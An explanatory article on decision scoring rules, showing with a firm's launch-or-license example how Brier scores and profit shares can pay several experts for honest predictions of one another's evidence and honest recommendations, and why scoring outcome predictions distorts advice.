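# Paying Several Experts for Honest Predictions of Each Other's Evidence and for Honest Recommendations

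## What does the principal ask of her experts, and how does a scoring rule reward honesty?

People who have to make a decision often depend on others who know more than they do, as when an investor hires an analyst. Economists and computer scientists who work on information elicitation design payments that make it worthwhile for self-interested people to report what they know. The decision maker, called the principal, asks experts for advice, acts on it and pays them for it. She cannot check directly whether an expert believes what he says, so she has to base his payment on what he reported and what she later observes.

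Since the 1950s, there has been a good way to pay an expert who only predicts something that nobody involved can influence, such as rain. The problem is harder when the principal acts on what the expert tells her, because her action then affects what happens. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (presented in 2020, with a fuller version in 2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments make an expert both recommend the best action and predict honestly, first for one expert and then for several.

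### The model

The principal must choose one action from a finite list of at least two. Her choice leads, with some randomness, to an outcome that has some value to her. Before anyone acts, each expert has private information, called his evidence. For example, a geologist may have seen a core sample, and an accountant may have seen the books. The principal wants to take the action with the highest expected value given all the experts' evidence.

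Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that everyone starts from the same probabilities, which economists call a common prior. The prior assigns a probability to every combination of evidence the experts might hold and, for each action and each such combination, a probability to each outcome. Each expert uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on his own evidence, which gives him beliefs about what the others have seen and what each action would bring about. Experts in this model therefore disagree only because they have seen different evidence. This is a strong assumption, since real consultants also disagree because they reason differently, but without it there is no obvious way to merge several experts' opinions into one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that every combination of evidence has positive probability, so one expert's report can never rule out another's.

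Events then run in this order:

1. The principal announces how she will pay and commits herself to it.
2. Each expert sees his own evidence.
3. All the experts report at the same time, without seeing one another's reports.
4. The principal puts the reports together and takes the recommended action.
5. She observes the outcome and pays each expert.

The principal commits only to the payments. She takes the action that looks best according to the reports, and does not promise to occasionally pick actions at random to test predictions. She also cannot make a payment depend on what another action would have led to, because she never finds out.

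Experts don't have to report simultaneously. In a prediction market, for instance, traders revise a public probability one after another. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a trader who takes part in several rounds may state a false probability early on to mislead the others, then profit from correcting their mistakes. An expert who reports only once, without seeing the others' reports, can't do this.

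### Four reports from each expert

In the scheme that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe for several experts, each expert submits:

- his own evidence;
- an evidence prediction, meaning his probabilities for what evidence the other experts hold;
- a recommendation, which names an action for each possible combination of the others' evidence;
- the expected value, to the principal, of following that recommendation in each of those cases.

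The principal asks her experts for evidence rather than conclusions because, under a common prior, she can combine their evidence into a joint opinion, which she can't do with their opinions alone. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) gives a small example. Alice wants to know the chance of rain tomorrow. Bob says 80% and Carol says 10%. Alice cannot sensibly combine the two figures until she learns that Bob spent the day studying radar images and Carol glanced out of the window.

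Each expert has to speak before he knows what the others have seen, so he recommends a plan that prescribes an action for each set of evidence they might report. The principal then looks up the action each expert's plan prescribes for the evidence the others reported. If the actions differ, she can choose one by majority vote. With honest experts the vote should be a formality, because the actions all rest on the same full set of evidence and the same prior, and so can differ only where two actions are equally good.

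A recommendation is honest if, in every case it covers, no other action has a higher expected value according to the expert's beliefs. An evidence prediction is honest if it states the probabilities he holds. The principal could also request an outcome prediction, which gives the expert's probabilities for everything that might happen if she follows his advice. But paying for the accuracy of outcome predictions causes problems, so she asks only for an expected value, the fourth item on the list.

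### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated set of probabilities, together with the event that actually occurs, into a payment. Meteorologists were the first to need one, for grading forecasts. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that existing grading methods tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would grade well than to work out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a grade to remove this temptation. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the computer scientist John McCarthy with first clearly stating, in 1956, the general property that such a grade needs.

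Write q for the probabilities an expert really holds and r for the ones he reports. Let S(r, e) be his payment if he reports r and the event e occurs, and let S(r, q) be the payment he expects, averaging over events with his true probabilities q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(r, q) for every q and every r,

so that no false report has a higher expected payment than the truth. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when r = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the definition in this form. (Many statisticians treat the score as a penalty and turn the inequality round, which changes nothing of substance.)

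A payment rule can easily seem fair and still fail this condition. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an analyst who believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. If the investor pays him, in some unit of money, the probability he gave to whatever happened, he expects 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 from reporting 0.75, but 0.75 from claiming to be certain of success. The rule is not proper because it rewards exaggeration.

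Suppose she instead pays him 1 if the outcome he called more likely occurs, and nothing otherwise. Every report above one half then earns him 0.75 on average, and every report below one half earns him 0.25. He has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to be exact, since 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same. This rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, as is a flat fee, which pays the same for any report. A principal who wants the expert's exact probability needs a strictly proper rule.

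### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

The Brier score, in the form that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, pays

S(r, e) = 2r(e) − Σ r(e′)²,

where r(e) is the probability the expert gave to the event that occurred and the sum runs over all the events that could have occurred. A confident and correct expert, who gave probability 1 to what happened, receives 2 − 1 = 1. A confident and wrong one receives 0 − 1 = −1. The subtracted sum is what discourages exaggeration: it grows as the expert piles his probability onto fewer events, and he loses it whatever happens.

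Brier wrote the score as a penalty between 0 and 2, and the payment above is 1 minus that penalty. He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's average penalty was 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell the days apart and said 30% every time would have averaged 0.42.

The proof that honesty is the best report takes a few lines. The expert holds q and reports r. His expected payment is

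S(r, q) = Σ q(e) × [2r(e) − Σ r(e′)²] = 2 Σ q(e)r(e) − Σ r(e)².

The second step uses the fact that the probabilities q(e) add up to 1, so that averaging leaves the subtracted sum unchanged. Now add Σ q(e)² and take it away again. The terms rearrange into

S(r, q) = Σ q(e)² − Σ (q(e) − r(e))².

The first sum depends only on the expert's true beliefs, so his report cannot change it. The second is the squared distance between the probabilities he believes and those he reports, which is zero if they match on every event and positive otherwise. A misreport therefore lowers his expected payment by exactly this squared distance. Only the honest report maximizes his expected payment, as strict propriety requires.

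If the analyst honestly reports 0.75, his expected score is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If he reports 0.9, he is off by 0.15 on both success and failure, so his expected score falls by 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, to 0.58. The loss is 0.125 if he claims certainty of success but only 0.005 if he is off by 0.05, so large misstatements reduce his expected score far more than small ones. The principal can multiply the score by any positive number to make the payments large enough to matter, or add a constant so that nobody ever owes her money, and the honest report will still have the highest expected score.

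An expert also gains from knowing more. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) includes a lemma that, under a common prior, the better-informed of two people expects the higher score from any strictly proper rule. For example, under the Brier score, someone who gives success a probability of 0.5 expects a score of 0.5. If he could first see evidence that would move his probability to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance, he would expect a score of 0.625 either way.

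Other rules are also strictly proper, such as the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel mention that the forecasting site Metaculus uses it, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. The Brier score has the advantage here of staying within fixed limits and being easy to prove strictly proper.

### Experts who care only about expected pay

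The proof compares average payments, so it assumes a risk-neutral expert, one who is indifferent between a gamble and a sure sum equal to the gamble's average. Liu and Saona use their analyst to show what can happen when an expert dislikes risk. Their version of the score pays 100 × [1 − (error)²], where the error is the gap between the reported probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The honest report of 0.75 pays 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5 to get the sure 75, which gives the investor a forecast that contains none of his knowledge. If the investor knows how the analyst values money, she can adjust the payments to fit. If she doesn't, she can pay him in chances of winning a fixed prize.

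The other assumption is that the expert has no stake in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he would gain from overstating the chance of rain, and an ordinary scoring rule may well pay too little to stop him. Boutilier shows how to add a compensating payment that restores honesty when the principal knows exactly what the expert stands to gain from each decision. If she knows this only roughly, she cannot in general guarantee an honest report, but Boutilier shows how to limit how far it will stray from the truth.

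Oesterheld and Conitzer set both problems aside by assuming that the experts are risk-neutral and care only about their pay. Any incentive to mislead the principal must then come from the payments.

### A firm that can launch or license

Suppose a firm has developed a product and can either launch it or license it to another company. Licensing brings in 4 million for certain. A launch brings in 10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

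The firm consults two experts. Expert 2 has studied the market, and his evidence shows either strong or weak demand. Expert 1 has his own evidence, perhaps from technical tests of the product. Based on this evidence, he thinks that demand is strong with probability 0.7, and that a launch would succeed with probability 0.6 if demand is strong and 0.2 if it is weak.

| Expert 2's evidence | Expert 1's probability for it | Expected value of launching | Value of licensing | Better action |
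|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 0.7 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 4 | Launch |
| Weak demand | 0.3 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 4 | License |

The best plan is to launch if demand is strong and license if it is weak. Before anyone reveals Expert 2's evidence, the plan's expected value is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4. Always launching would be worth 4.8, and always licensing would be worth 4.

An honest Expert 1 thus reports his test results, his probabilities of 0.7 for strong demand and 0.3 for weak, the plan just described, and the expected values 6 and 4. The firm can later check some of these reports. It can compare the 0.7 with the demand that Expert 2 reports, provided that it also pays Expert 2 in a way that keeps him honest. If it launches, it could compare a stated success probability of 0.6 with the resulting 10 or 0. Both comparisons match a probability with an observed fact, which is all that the Brier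 score requires. The plan is harder to grade, because a firm that licenses its product never learns whether the launch would have worked.

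## Why can each expert be scored on the others' evidence without distortion?

By the time Expert 1 reports to the firm, Expert 2 has finished a market study that shows either strong or weak demand. Launching or licensing the product won't change what the study found. A payment for predicting the finding therefore gives Expert 1 no reason to prefer one action to another, and the firm can add it to whatever it pays him for his advice.

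### The proof

Let q be the probabilities an expert really holds for the others' evidence, and r the ones he reports. Let a be the plan he recommends, so that a(e) is the action it prescribes if the others hold evidence e. The principal pays him a strictly proper score S(r, e) for his prediction. She also makes a second payment, which depends on the evidence, the action and the outcome, but not on r. Write T(e, a(e)) for the average of this second payment when the evidence is e and she takes the action a(e). The expert's expected total is

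Σ q(e) S(r, e) + Σ q(e) T(e, a(e)).

The prediction r appears only in the first sum, and the plan a appears only in the second. The plan cannot change q, the probabilities of the evidence, because the experts had their evidence before the principal did anything. So the total is S(r, q) + V(a), where S(r, q) is the expected score and V(a) is the expected second payment.

If the expert submits the same prediction with plan a or plan b, his score is the same, so the totals differ by V(a) − V(b), just as they would if the principal paid no score. Adding the score therefore doesn't change how he ranks the plans, even if his prediction is a lie.

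If an expert submits the same plan but replaces the honest prediction q with a false one r, the second payment does not change. The total falls by S(q, q) − S(r, q), which is positive because the score is strictly proper. Under the Brier score, this difference is the squared distance between q and r.

The expert's report and his recommendation are thus separate problems. He does best by reporting q and recommending whichever plan maximizes V. Whether that plan is also best for the principal depends only on the second payment, because the score doesn't affect which plan he prefers to recommend.

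The proof requires that the second payment not depend on r. If the firm gave more shares to experts who predicted strong demand, Expert 1 could gain by overstating demand. A second payment that depends on r is harmless only if honesty maximizes it, because a false prediction then can't raise that payment and still loses on the score.

### A score and a share together

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce the two parts as separate examples. They first describe a single expert who predicts what the principal has privately observed. When there are several experts, each one predicts the evidence that the others report, rather than the principal's observation.

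In their Example 1, the principal pays the expert for his recommendation. For each possible evidence e, he receives c(e) times the value the principal obtains, where c(e) is a fixed nonnegative number. They interpret this as giving him shares in her project, which make him want what she wants. If c(e) is positive, he loses money by recommending an inferior action for that evidence. c(e) can vary with the evidence. The firm could pay Expert 1 more per million when demand is strong than when it is weak, and he would still want the better action in each case, because his plan names a separate action for each.

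Example 2 applies the Brier score to the evidence prediction. It strictly rewards an honest prediction, as would any other strictly proper scoring rule. On its own it gives the expert no reason to recommend well, because it pays the same whatever he recommends. Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that the two examples can be combined into one payment that strictly rewards honesty about both the evidence and the recommendation.

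Suppose the firm pays Expert 1 the Brier score for his prediction of demand, plus a share of 0.1 for every million the firm obtains. Expert 1 believes that demand is strong with probability 0.7. An honest prediction has an expected score of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Claiming 0.9 instead puts him off by 0.2 on both strong and weak demand, which lowers his expected score by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The honest plan is worth 5.4 million on average, so his expected share is 0.54. Always licensing is worth 4 million, which reduces his share to 0.40.

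| Prediction of strong demand | Recommended plan | Expected score | Expected value of share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | Launch if strong, license if weak (honest) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | Launch if strong, license if weak (honest) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| 0.7 (honest) | Always license | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | Always license | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Expert 1 loses 0.08 by exaggerating his prediction, whichever plan he recommends, and 0.14 by recommending the worse plan, whichever prediction he makes. Neither lie reduces the loss from the other.

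The firm can also set the size of each part separately. If it multiplied the score by ten, the exaggeration would cost 0.8 and the bad plan would still cost 0.14. Experts would still do best by being honest in both parts.

### Evidence that the action cannot change

The proof relies on the action not affecting the evidence. The two can still be statistically dependent, and under a good plan they will be. If the firm follows Expert 1's honest plan, it launches exactly when demand is strong, so someone who saw only the firm's decision could infer what Expert 2 had found.

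That correlation exists because the evidence determines the action. Given that the firm has launched under this plan, the probability that demand was strong is 1. If the firm had instead decided to launch whatever the evidence, or to license whatever the evidence, the probability would be 0.7. Expert 1 can change the correlation by recommending a different plan, but his expected score depends only on his prediction and the 0.7, which he can't change.

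The scoring could distort Expert 1's recommendation if Expert 2 carried out his survey after the firm had acted. Suppose Expert 2 would find strong demand with probability 0.95 after a launch, because of the advertising, but with probability 0.5 after a licence. Expert 1's honest prediction would have an expected score of 0.905 if the firm launched and 0.5 if it licensed. The difference of 0.405 is as much as his share would pay him on an extra 4 million of value, so he might well recommend a launch that was worth 3 million less to the firm than licensing.

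*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) calls the general requirement action-neutrality, meaning that an expert's report cannot change the probabilities of whatever the principal scores him on. The paper assumes this in its study of paid advice that language models help to interpret and grade. A signal that the principal obtained before the report meets the requirement, but the outcome of the recommended action generally does not if she always follows the advice.

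Other designs rely on the same separation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, describe a company that must choose which of two product lines to produce. It has its own noisy signal of their chances of success, and it pays experts to predict that signal. The signal is a proxy because it is related to how good an action is, but the choice of action doesn't affect it. The company can therefore score the experts and always choose the line that looks better, instead of sometimes picking the worse one at random. Frongillo and colleagues likewise score experts against a sample that the principal has drawn herself.

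*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) lists *Decision Scoring Rules* and proxy forecasting among the ways to keep a forecast informative when the forecast selects the action.

### Evidence that the principal always sees

It isn't enough that the action leaves the evidence alone. The principal must also be able to score the prediction whichever action she takes.

Suppose Expert 2 still tells the firm what his study found, and the firm still acts on it, but the firm won't pay Expert 1's score until sales figures confirm the finding. Sales figures exist only after a launch, so if the firm licenses the product instead, Expert 1 gets his share but no score.

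Under the honest plan the firm launches only when demand is strong, so "strong" is the only finding that sales figures can confirm. Expert 1's honest prediction of 0.7 would earn him 0.82 after each launch, or 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.574 on average. If he claimed to be certain of strong demand, he would earn 1 after each launch, or 0.7 on average. He would face no penalty for exaggerating, because the firm would never score him when demand turned out weak.

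The recommendation can suffer too. Suppose the firm adds 1 to the score, so that Expert 1 never owes it money. This would be harmless if the firm always paid the score, but here he collects the extra 1 only after a launch. These are his two best options:

- Recommend launching only if demand is strong, and claim to be certain that it is. This earns 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from the score and 0.54 from the share, or 1.94 in total.
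- Recommend launching whatever the demand, and honestly predict 0.7. This earns 1.58 from the score and 0.48 from the share, or 2.06 in total.

He would therefore recommend a launch even when demand is weak, which would cost the firm 0.6 million on average. Although the action doesn't affect demand in this example, Expert 1 has a stake in it because it determines whether anyone checks the prediction.

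Predictions of each action's outcome always have this problem, because the principal can take only one action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by Othman and Sandholm. One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The principal takes whichever looks better according to the expert's forecasts, then pays him a logarithmic score on the result. If he forecasts both honestly, she takes the first action and his expected score is about −0.69. If he lowers his forecast for the first action to 0.2 and forecasts the second honestly, she takes the second and his expected score rises to about −0.56. His false forecast is never scored, because she never takes the first action.

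*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) considers an expert who is scored on the outcome of an action that the expert's report influences, and writes the expected score as a sum over actions and outcomes. The report affects both the score and the probability that the principal takes each action. A proper scoring rule accounts only for the first effect. The second effect is absent when the expert predicts evidence, provided that the principal learns the evidence and pays the score in every case.

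### Reports that cannot influence other reports

The firm doesn't observe Expert 2's evidence directly. It observes what he reports, and it scores Expert 1 against that report. So Expert 1 must be unable to influence the report, as well as the evidence behind it. (Whether Expert 2 has good reason to be honest is a separate matter, which depends on how the firm pays him.)

When the experts report simultaneously, none of them can influence what the others say. If Expert 2 hears Expert 1 first, however, Expert 1 may be able to influence Expert 2's report. Suppose Expert 2's study will show strong demand with probability 0.7. Suppose also that a forecast of 0.9 or more for strong demand makes Expert 2 doubt his own work, so that he reports strong demand two times out of three when his study shows weak demand. After such a forecast, Expert 2 would report strong demand with probability 0.7 + 0.3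 × 2/3 = 0.9. By forecasting 0.9 instead of 0.7, Expert 1 would make his forecast accurate and raise his expected score from 0.58 to 0.82.

As a result, the firm would sometimes launch when demand is weak. The average value of the project would fall from 5.4 million to 5 million, and Expert 1's share from 0.54 million to 0.50 million. But his total would still rise from 1.12 million to 1.32 million, because misleading the firm would raise his payment from the score by much more than it would lower his share.

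Experts can safely report one after another if the principal scores them against something fixed beforehand. In Wang and Pfeiffer's setup, each expert sees the previous forecast before giving his own. The company scores every forecast against its own signal, which no expert can influence, and pays each expert the improvement in score over the previous forecast. Subtracting the previous score doesn't distort an expert's incentives, because he can't change the earlier forecast. Each expert should still report only once, to avoid the early bluffing that Chen and colleagues describe in markets with several rounds.

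### Experts who dislike risk

The proof adds two expected payments. A risk-neutral expert cares only about that sum, but a risk-averse one also cares about how the two payments vary together. In the firm's case, an honest Expert 1 receives 1.82 if demand is strong and the launch succeeds, 0.82 if demand is strong and the launch fails, and 0.42 if demand is weak.

Suppose he owes someone 1.2 and has no use for any money beyond that. This is an extreme form of risk aversion that keeps the arithmetic easy. If the firm gave him only the share, he could never receive more than 1, so he could use all of it. When demand is strong, a launch would bring him 0.6 on average and a licence 0.4, so he would recommend the launch.

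Now the firm adds the Brier score, and he predicts honestly. If demand is strong, the score alone pays him 0.82. A licence raises his total to 1.22, which is certain to clear the debt. A launch clears it with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves him with 0.82. The money he can use after a launch therefore averages 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.82, or about 1.05, so he prefers the licence. Adding a score for the evidence prediction has changed his recommendation, which the proof rules out for a risk-neutral expert.

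In general, a risk-averse expert maximizes the average of u(score + share), where u is a curve that flattens as his income grows. That average does not split into separate parts for the score and the share. How much a bad recommendation hurts him therefore depends on how much he expects the score to pay, and he may also distort his prediction to insure himself against a failed launch.

The firm can restore the split by paying him in chances of winning a fixed prize. His total in this example always lies between −1 and 2, so the firm can add 1, divide by 3 and use the result as his probability of winning. Whatever his attitude to risk, he then wants the highest overall chance of winning, which is again the sum of one part for the prediction and one for the recommendation.

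### When a report slightly affects its own grading

In practice, an expert's report may slightly influence what the principal scores him against. For example, a clerk who files Expert 2's findings might have read Expert 1's forecast. Della Penna works out how much such influence can weaken the incentive to be honest.

He calls the thing an expert is scored against a label. Here the label is the entry "strong" or "weak" that the firm uses to calculate Expert 1's score. He compares the label the principal actually uses with a reference label, which the expert's report cannot directly influence. Two numbers then matter:

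- ε is the largest gap between the probabilities of the actual label and those of the reference label. Della Penna measures it by total variation, the greatest difference in the probability that the two assign to any event. With only two possible labels, this is the difference in the probability of "strong". The limit has to hold for every combination of evidence and reports, with the principal's decision held fixed.
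- L measures how sensitive the payment is to the label. For a payment with fixed limits, L can be the highest possible payment minus the lowest. The Brier score runs from −1 to 1, so L = 2. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, and no finite L works for it.

Della Penna proves that the advantage of honesty over any other report falls by at most 2Lε. Shifting the label's probabilities by ε can change an expected payment by at most Lε, so in the worst case the expected payment for honesty falls by Lε and the expected payment for the other report rises by Lε.

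He also shows that no smaller bound would hold in general. Suppose the reference label is a fair coin flip and an expert earns 1 for calling it correctly, so neither call has an advantage. If the person recording the label is biased and writes "heads" with probability 0.6 whatever the expert calls, then calling heads wins with probability 0.6 and calling tails with probability 0.4. Here L = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the difference of 0.2 equals 2Lε. If the bias arises only when the expert calls heads, tails still wins half the time and the difference falls to 0.1. A principal who can limit only how far an expert's own report moves the label therefore gets a smaller bound, Lε, but this limit does nothing about a constant bias that every expert can learn to exploit.

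Suppose the firm bases its decision on Expert 2's own report, and the clerk's entry affects only Expert 1's pay. Suppose also that, whatever Expert 2 has found, the clerk enters the wrong finding in at most one case in a hundred. Then ε = 0.01 and 2Lε = 0.04. Expert 1's advantage from predicting 0.7 instead of 0.9 is 0.08 with a perfect clerk, so it is at least 0.04 with this one. If the clerk made errors in two cases in a hundred, 2Lε would be 0.08, and the bound would no longer guarantee that predicting 0.7 is better.

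Smaller misstatements are harder to rule out. With an accurate label, misstating the probability by d lowers Expert 1's expected score by only 2d², so the bound guarantees that honesty scores higher only if d is greater than √(Lε). With ε = 0.01 this is about 0.14, so the bound gives no guarantee against saying 0.8 instead of 0.7. Even so, he might gain nothing by saying 0.8. If the grading moved the probability of "strong" down to 0.69 when he was honest and up to 0.71 when he exaggerated, reports of 0.7 and 0.8 would both have an expected score of 0.572. But a report of 0.75 would have an expected score of 0.585, so a principal who wants precise probabilities does need a very accurate label.

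Della Penna's condition has another term for experts who care about the decision itself, as those in Boutilier's model do. Let D be the most that an expert could gain outside his pay by steering the decision, and let m be the smallest advantage that honest advice has in pay when the label is perfect. Honesty remains best if

m > D + 2Lε.

Suppose the company that wants the licence secretly promises Expert 1 a reward if it gets the licence. He can raise the chance of that from 0.3 to 1 by recommending that the firm always license, so he gains 0.7 times the reward in expectation. He loses 0.14 on his share, so any reward above 0.2 is enough to corrupt him.

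The firm could triple his share, which would raise the loss to 0.42 and the necessary reward to 0.6. Larger payments can outweigh any fixed outside interest, as long as m is greater than 2Lε. They don't help against a leaky label, because scaling the payment scales the advantage of honesty and the possible gain from manipulation by the same factor. The firm has to reduce ε instead. It could keep the forecast from the clerk, or it could randomly select a proportion p of cases and have someone who is sure to get the entry right make it. The second method reduces ε to (1 − p)ε, provided that Expert 1's report doesn't influence the selection.

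## Why does the same kind of score spoil the recommendation?

The Brier score gets Expert 1 to predict demand honestly, and it would also get him to predict the outcome honestly if the firm used it there. But he chooses the action whose outcome he predicts, and some actions have outcomes that are much easier to predict than others.

An honest prediction has an expected Brier score of Σ q², where q stands for the expert's true probabilities. His recommendation can't change this sum when he predicts demand. But when he predicts an outcome, q depends on the action he recommends, so he can raise the sum by recommending a different action. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 when the outcome is certain.

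### Why the expert recommends the licence

Suppose demand is strong. A launch then brings in 10 million with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, so an honest prediction of its outcome has an expected score of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Licensing brings in 4 million for certain, so an honest prediction scores 1. If the firm pays Expert 1 only this score, he will recommend licensing, and the firm will get 4 million instead of the 6 million a launch would bring in on average.

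When demand is weak, an honest prediction for a launch has an expected score of 0.68, so he again recommends licensing, this time correctly. He therefore recommends licensing whatever the demand, which is worth 4 million to the firm instead of 5.4 million.

He doesn't even have a reason to prefer licensing to something worse. If the firm could also destroy the product and receive nothing, he would earn 1 for recommending that. In Example 3, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the best action, which leads to each of m outcomes with equal probability, with a bad action whose outcome is certain. Honest predictions earn 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so with ten possible outcomes the expert would earn ten times as much for recommending the bad action.

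The firm couldn't detect the problem by checking his forecasts, which would all be accurate. Switching to the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, wouldn't help either, because an honest expert would expect a score of about −0.67 for the launch and 0 for the licence.

### Adding a share

One fix is to also pay the expert a share of the project, so that bad advice costs him money. Suppose the share pays him c for every million the firm obtains. With strong demand, Expert 1 expects 0.52 + 6c if he recommends the launch and 1 + 4c if he recommends the licence. He therefore recommends the launch if 2c is greater than 0.48, which means c must be greater than 0.24. At exactly 0.24, he is indifferent.

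But the firm has to set the share before it knows what he believes. Suppose his evidence had instead led him to think a launch would succeed with probability 0.41. The launch would be worth 4.1 million, only 0.1 million more than licensing. His expected score would still be about 0.48 lower for the launch than for the licence, so the share would have to exceed 4.8.

| Probability that a launch succeeds | Gain from launching instead of licensing (millions) | Loss in expected score | Share needed to offset the loss |
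|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.480 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.484 | 4.84 |
| 0.401 | 0.01 | 0.480 | 48.04 |

As the probability of success falls towards 0.4, the firm's gain from launching shrinks to zero, while the expert's loss in score stays close to 0.48. No finite share is therefore large enough to offset that loss for every belief he might hold. Shrinking the score doesn't help, because only the ratio between the score and the share matters, so any positive weight on the score leaves some cases in which he gives the wrong advice.

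A large share limits the damage. The score's bias toward licensing is never more than 0.5 in this example, so an expert with a share of c won't give advice that costs the firm more than 0.5/c million. With a share of 5, the firm could lose at most 0.1 million. A firm that can tolerate small mistakes might accept this, but it would be paying a great deal for advice to get a forecast as well.

### What earlier work had found

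The problem first came up in work on markets. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed that a principal open a prediction market for each action, take the action the markets favour, and cancel the bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example in which this goes wrong. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays him for improving the forecast's Brier score.

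If he reports honestly, the company invests in wind, and he earns nothing because he has not improved the wind forecast. If he corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind cannot make a profit, the company invests in solar, which he considers the worse investment, and he expects to earn 2/9 for his correction.

As far as Oesterheld and Conitzer know, Othman and Sandholm were the first to point out such incentive problems, in 2010. They studied a principal who always takes the action with the highest reported probability of success, where the only outcomes are success and failure. They showed that no payment can strictly reward an honest probability for every action, because an expert loses nothing by misreporting the probabilities for actions the principal won't take.

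They also found a payment that works for the action she does take. If the expert reports a probability p for that action, he receives 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure. If the true probability is t, his expected payment is

t² − (p − t)².

Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the expert loses by misreporting t, an action's probability of success, as he would under the Brier score. But an honest report earns him t² on average, which rises with t, so he wants the principal to take the action most likely to succeed. The rule pays 1 for a certain success and 0 for a certain failure, while the ordinary Brier score pays the same for both.

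The rule no longer works if a principal uses it to pay successive traders for how much each improves the forecast. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) retells Othman and Sandholm's example of a trader who believes that two actions would succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.75, when the market has them at 0.8 and 0.3. If he corrects the 0.3 to 0.75, the principal takes the first action and he earns nothing. If he instead reports 0.81 for the second action, she takes it, and he profits because he moved its forecast much closer to the truth. His payment is his own score minus the previous forecast's score for the action taken, so he can gain by steering her towards an action that the market had forecast badly. An expert who receives his own score, with nothing subtracted, doesn't have this incentive.

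With only two outcomes, the probability of success determines both the whole outcome prediction and its expected value, so a payment that rewards honesty about one also rewards honesty about the other. With three or more outcomes, different predictions can have the same expected value. For example, a 0.4 chance of 10 million and a certain 4 million both have an expected value of 4 million.

Chen and Kash extended the analysis to any number of outcomes and to other ways of choosing an action. For a principal who maximizes expected value, they propose the payment

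2my − m²,

where m is the expected value calculated from the expert's reported probabilities and y is the value that the principal obtains. They describe this payment as one that strictly rewards honest probabilities for the action taken. That is true with two outcomes, but not in general with more, because the reported probabilities affect the payment only through m. An expert who believes that an action has a 0.4 chance of bringing in 10 million could instead predict 4 million for certain. Either way m is 4, so he would receive the same payment whatever happened.

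Chen and colleagues later asked which principals can get a single expert to recommend the action they most prefer. They found that, subject to a technical condition, a suitable payment exists exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the principal's preferences. This means that she never strictly prefers tossing a coin between two actions to taking the better one. No payment works, for example, for a minister who would rather toss a coin to decide which of two towns gets a new hospital than choose one of them. An expert who reports before the toss can't expect to be paid more for recommending it than for recommending the better-paid of the two towns, so he never strictly prefers to recommend the toss.

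A principal who maximizes expected value qualifies, and Chen and colleagues point out that she can give the expert a percentage of the profit. They also showed that if the principal's preferences are strictly convex, the payment can strictly reward the full outcome prediction. For example, the Brier score is the right payment for a principal who wants the most predictable outcome. But expected value is not strictly convex, and they left open whether principals without strictly convex preferences could also reward the full prediction.

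### What a payment can reward

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this question for a principal who maximizes expected value. They study decision scoring rules, which pay an expert based on the expert's predictions, the observed evidence and the outcome of the recommended action. Such a rule is proper if, whatever the expert believes, giving an honest recommendation and honest predictions maximizes the expert's expected payment.

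Their Theorem 3.1 compares an honest outcome prediction P with a false one, R, for the same recommended plan. Suppose that for every possible piece of evidence:

- P and R have the same expected value;
- that expected value lies strictly between the lowest and the highest value the principal could obtain;
- R gives a positive probability to every outcome that has a positive probability under P.

Then, under any proper decision scoring rule, an expert who predicts the evidence honestly expects the same payment whether he reports P or R.

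A proper rule can therefore strictly reward the expert for reporting the recommended action's expected value, but generally not for reporting anything else about its outcome. For example, the firm can't strictly reward him for revealing how risky a launch is or how likely it is to bring in exactly 10 million.

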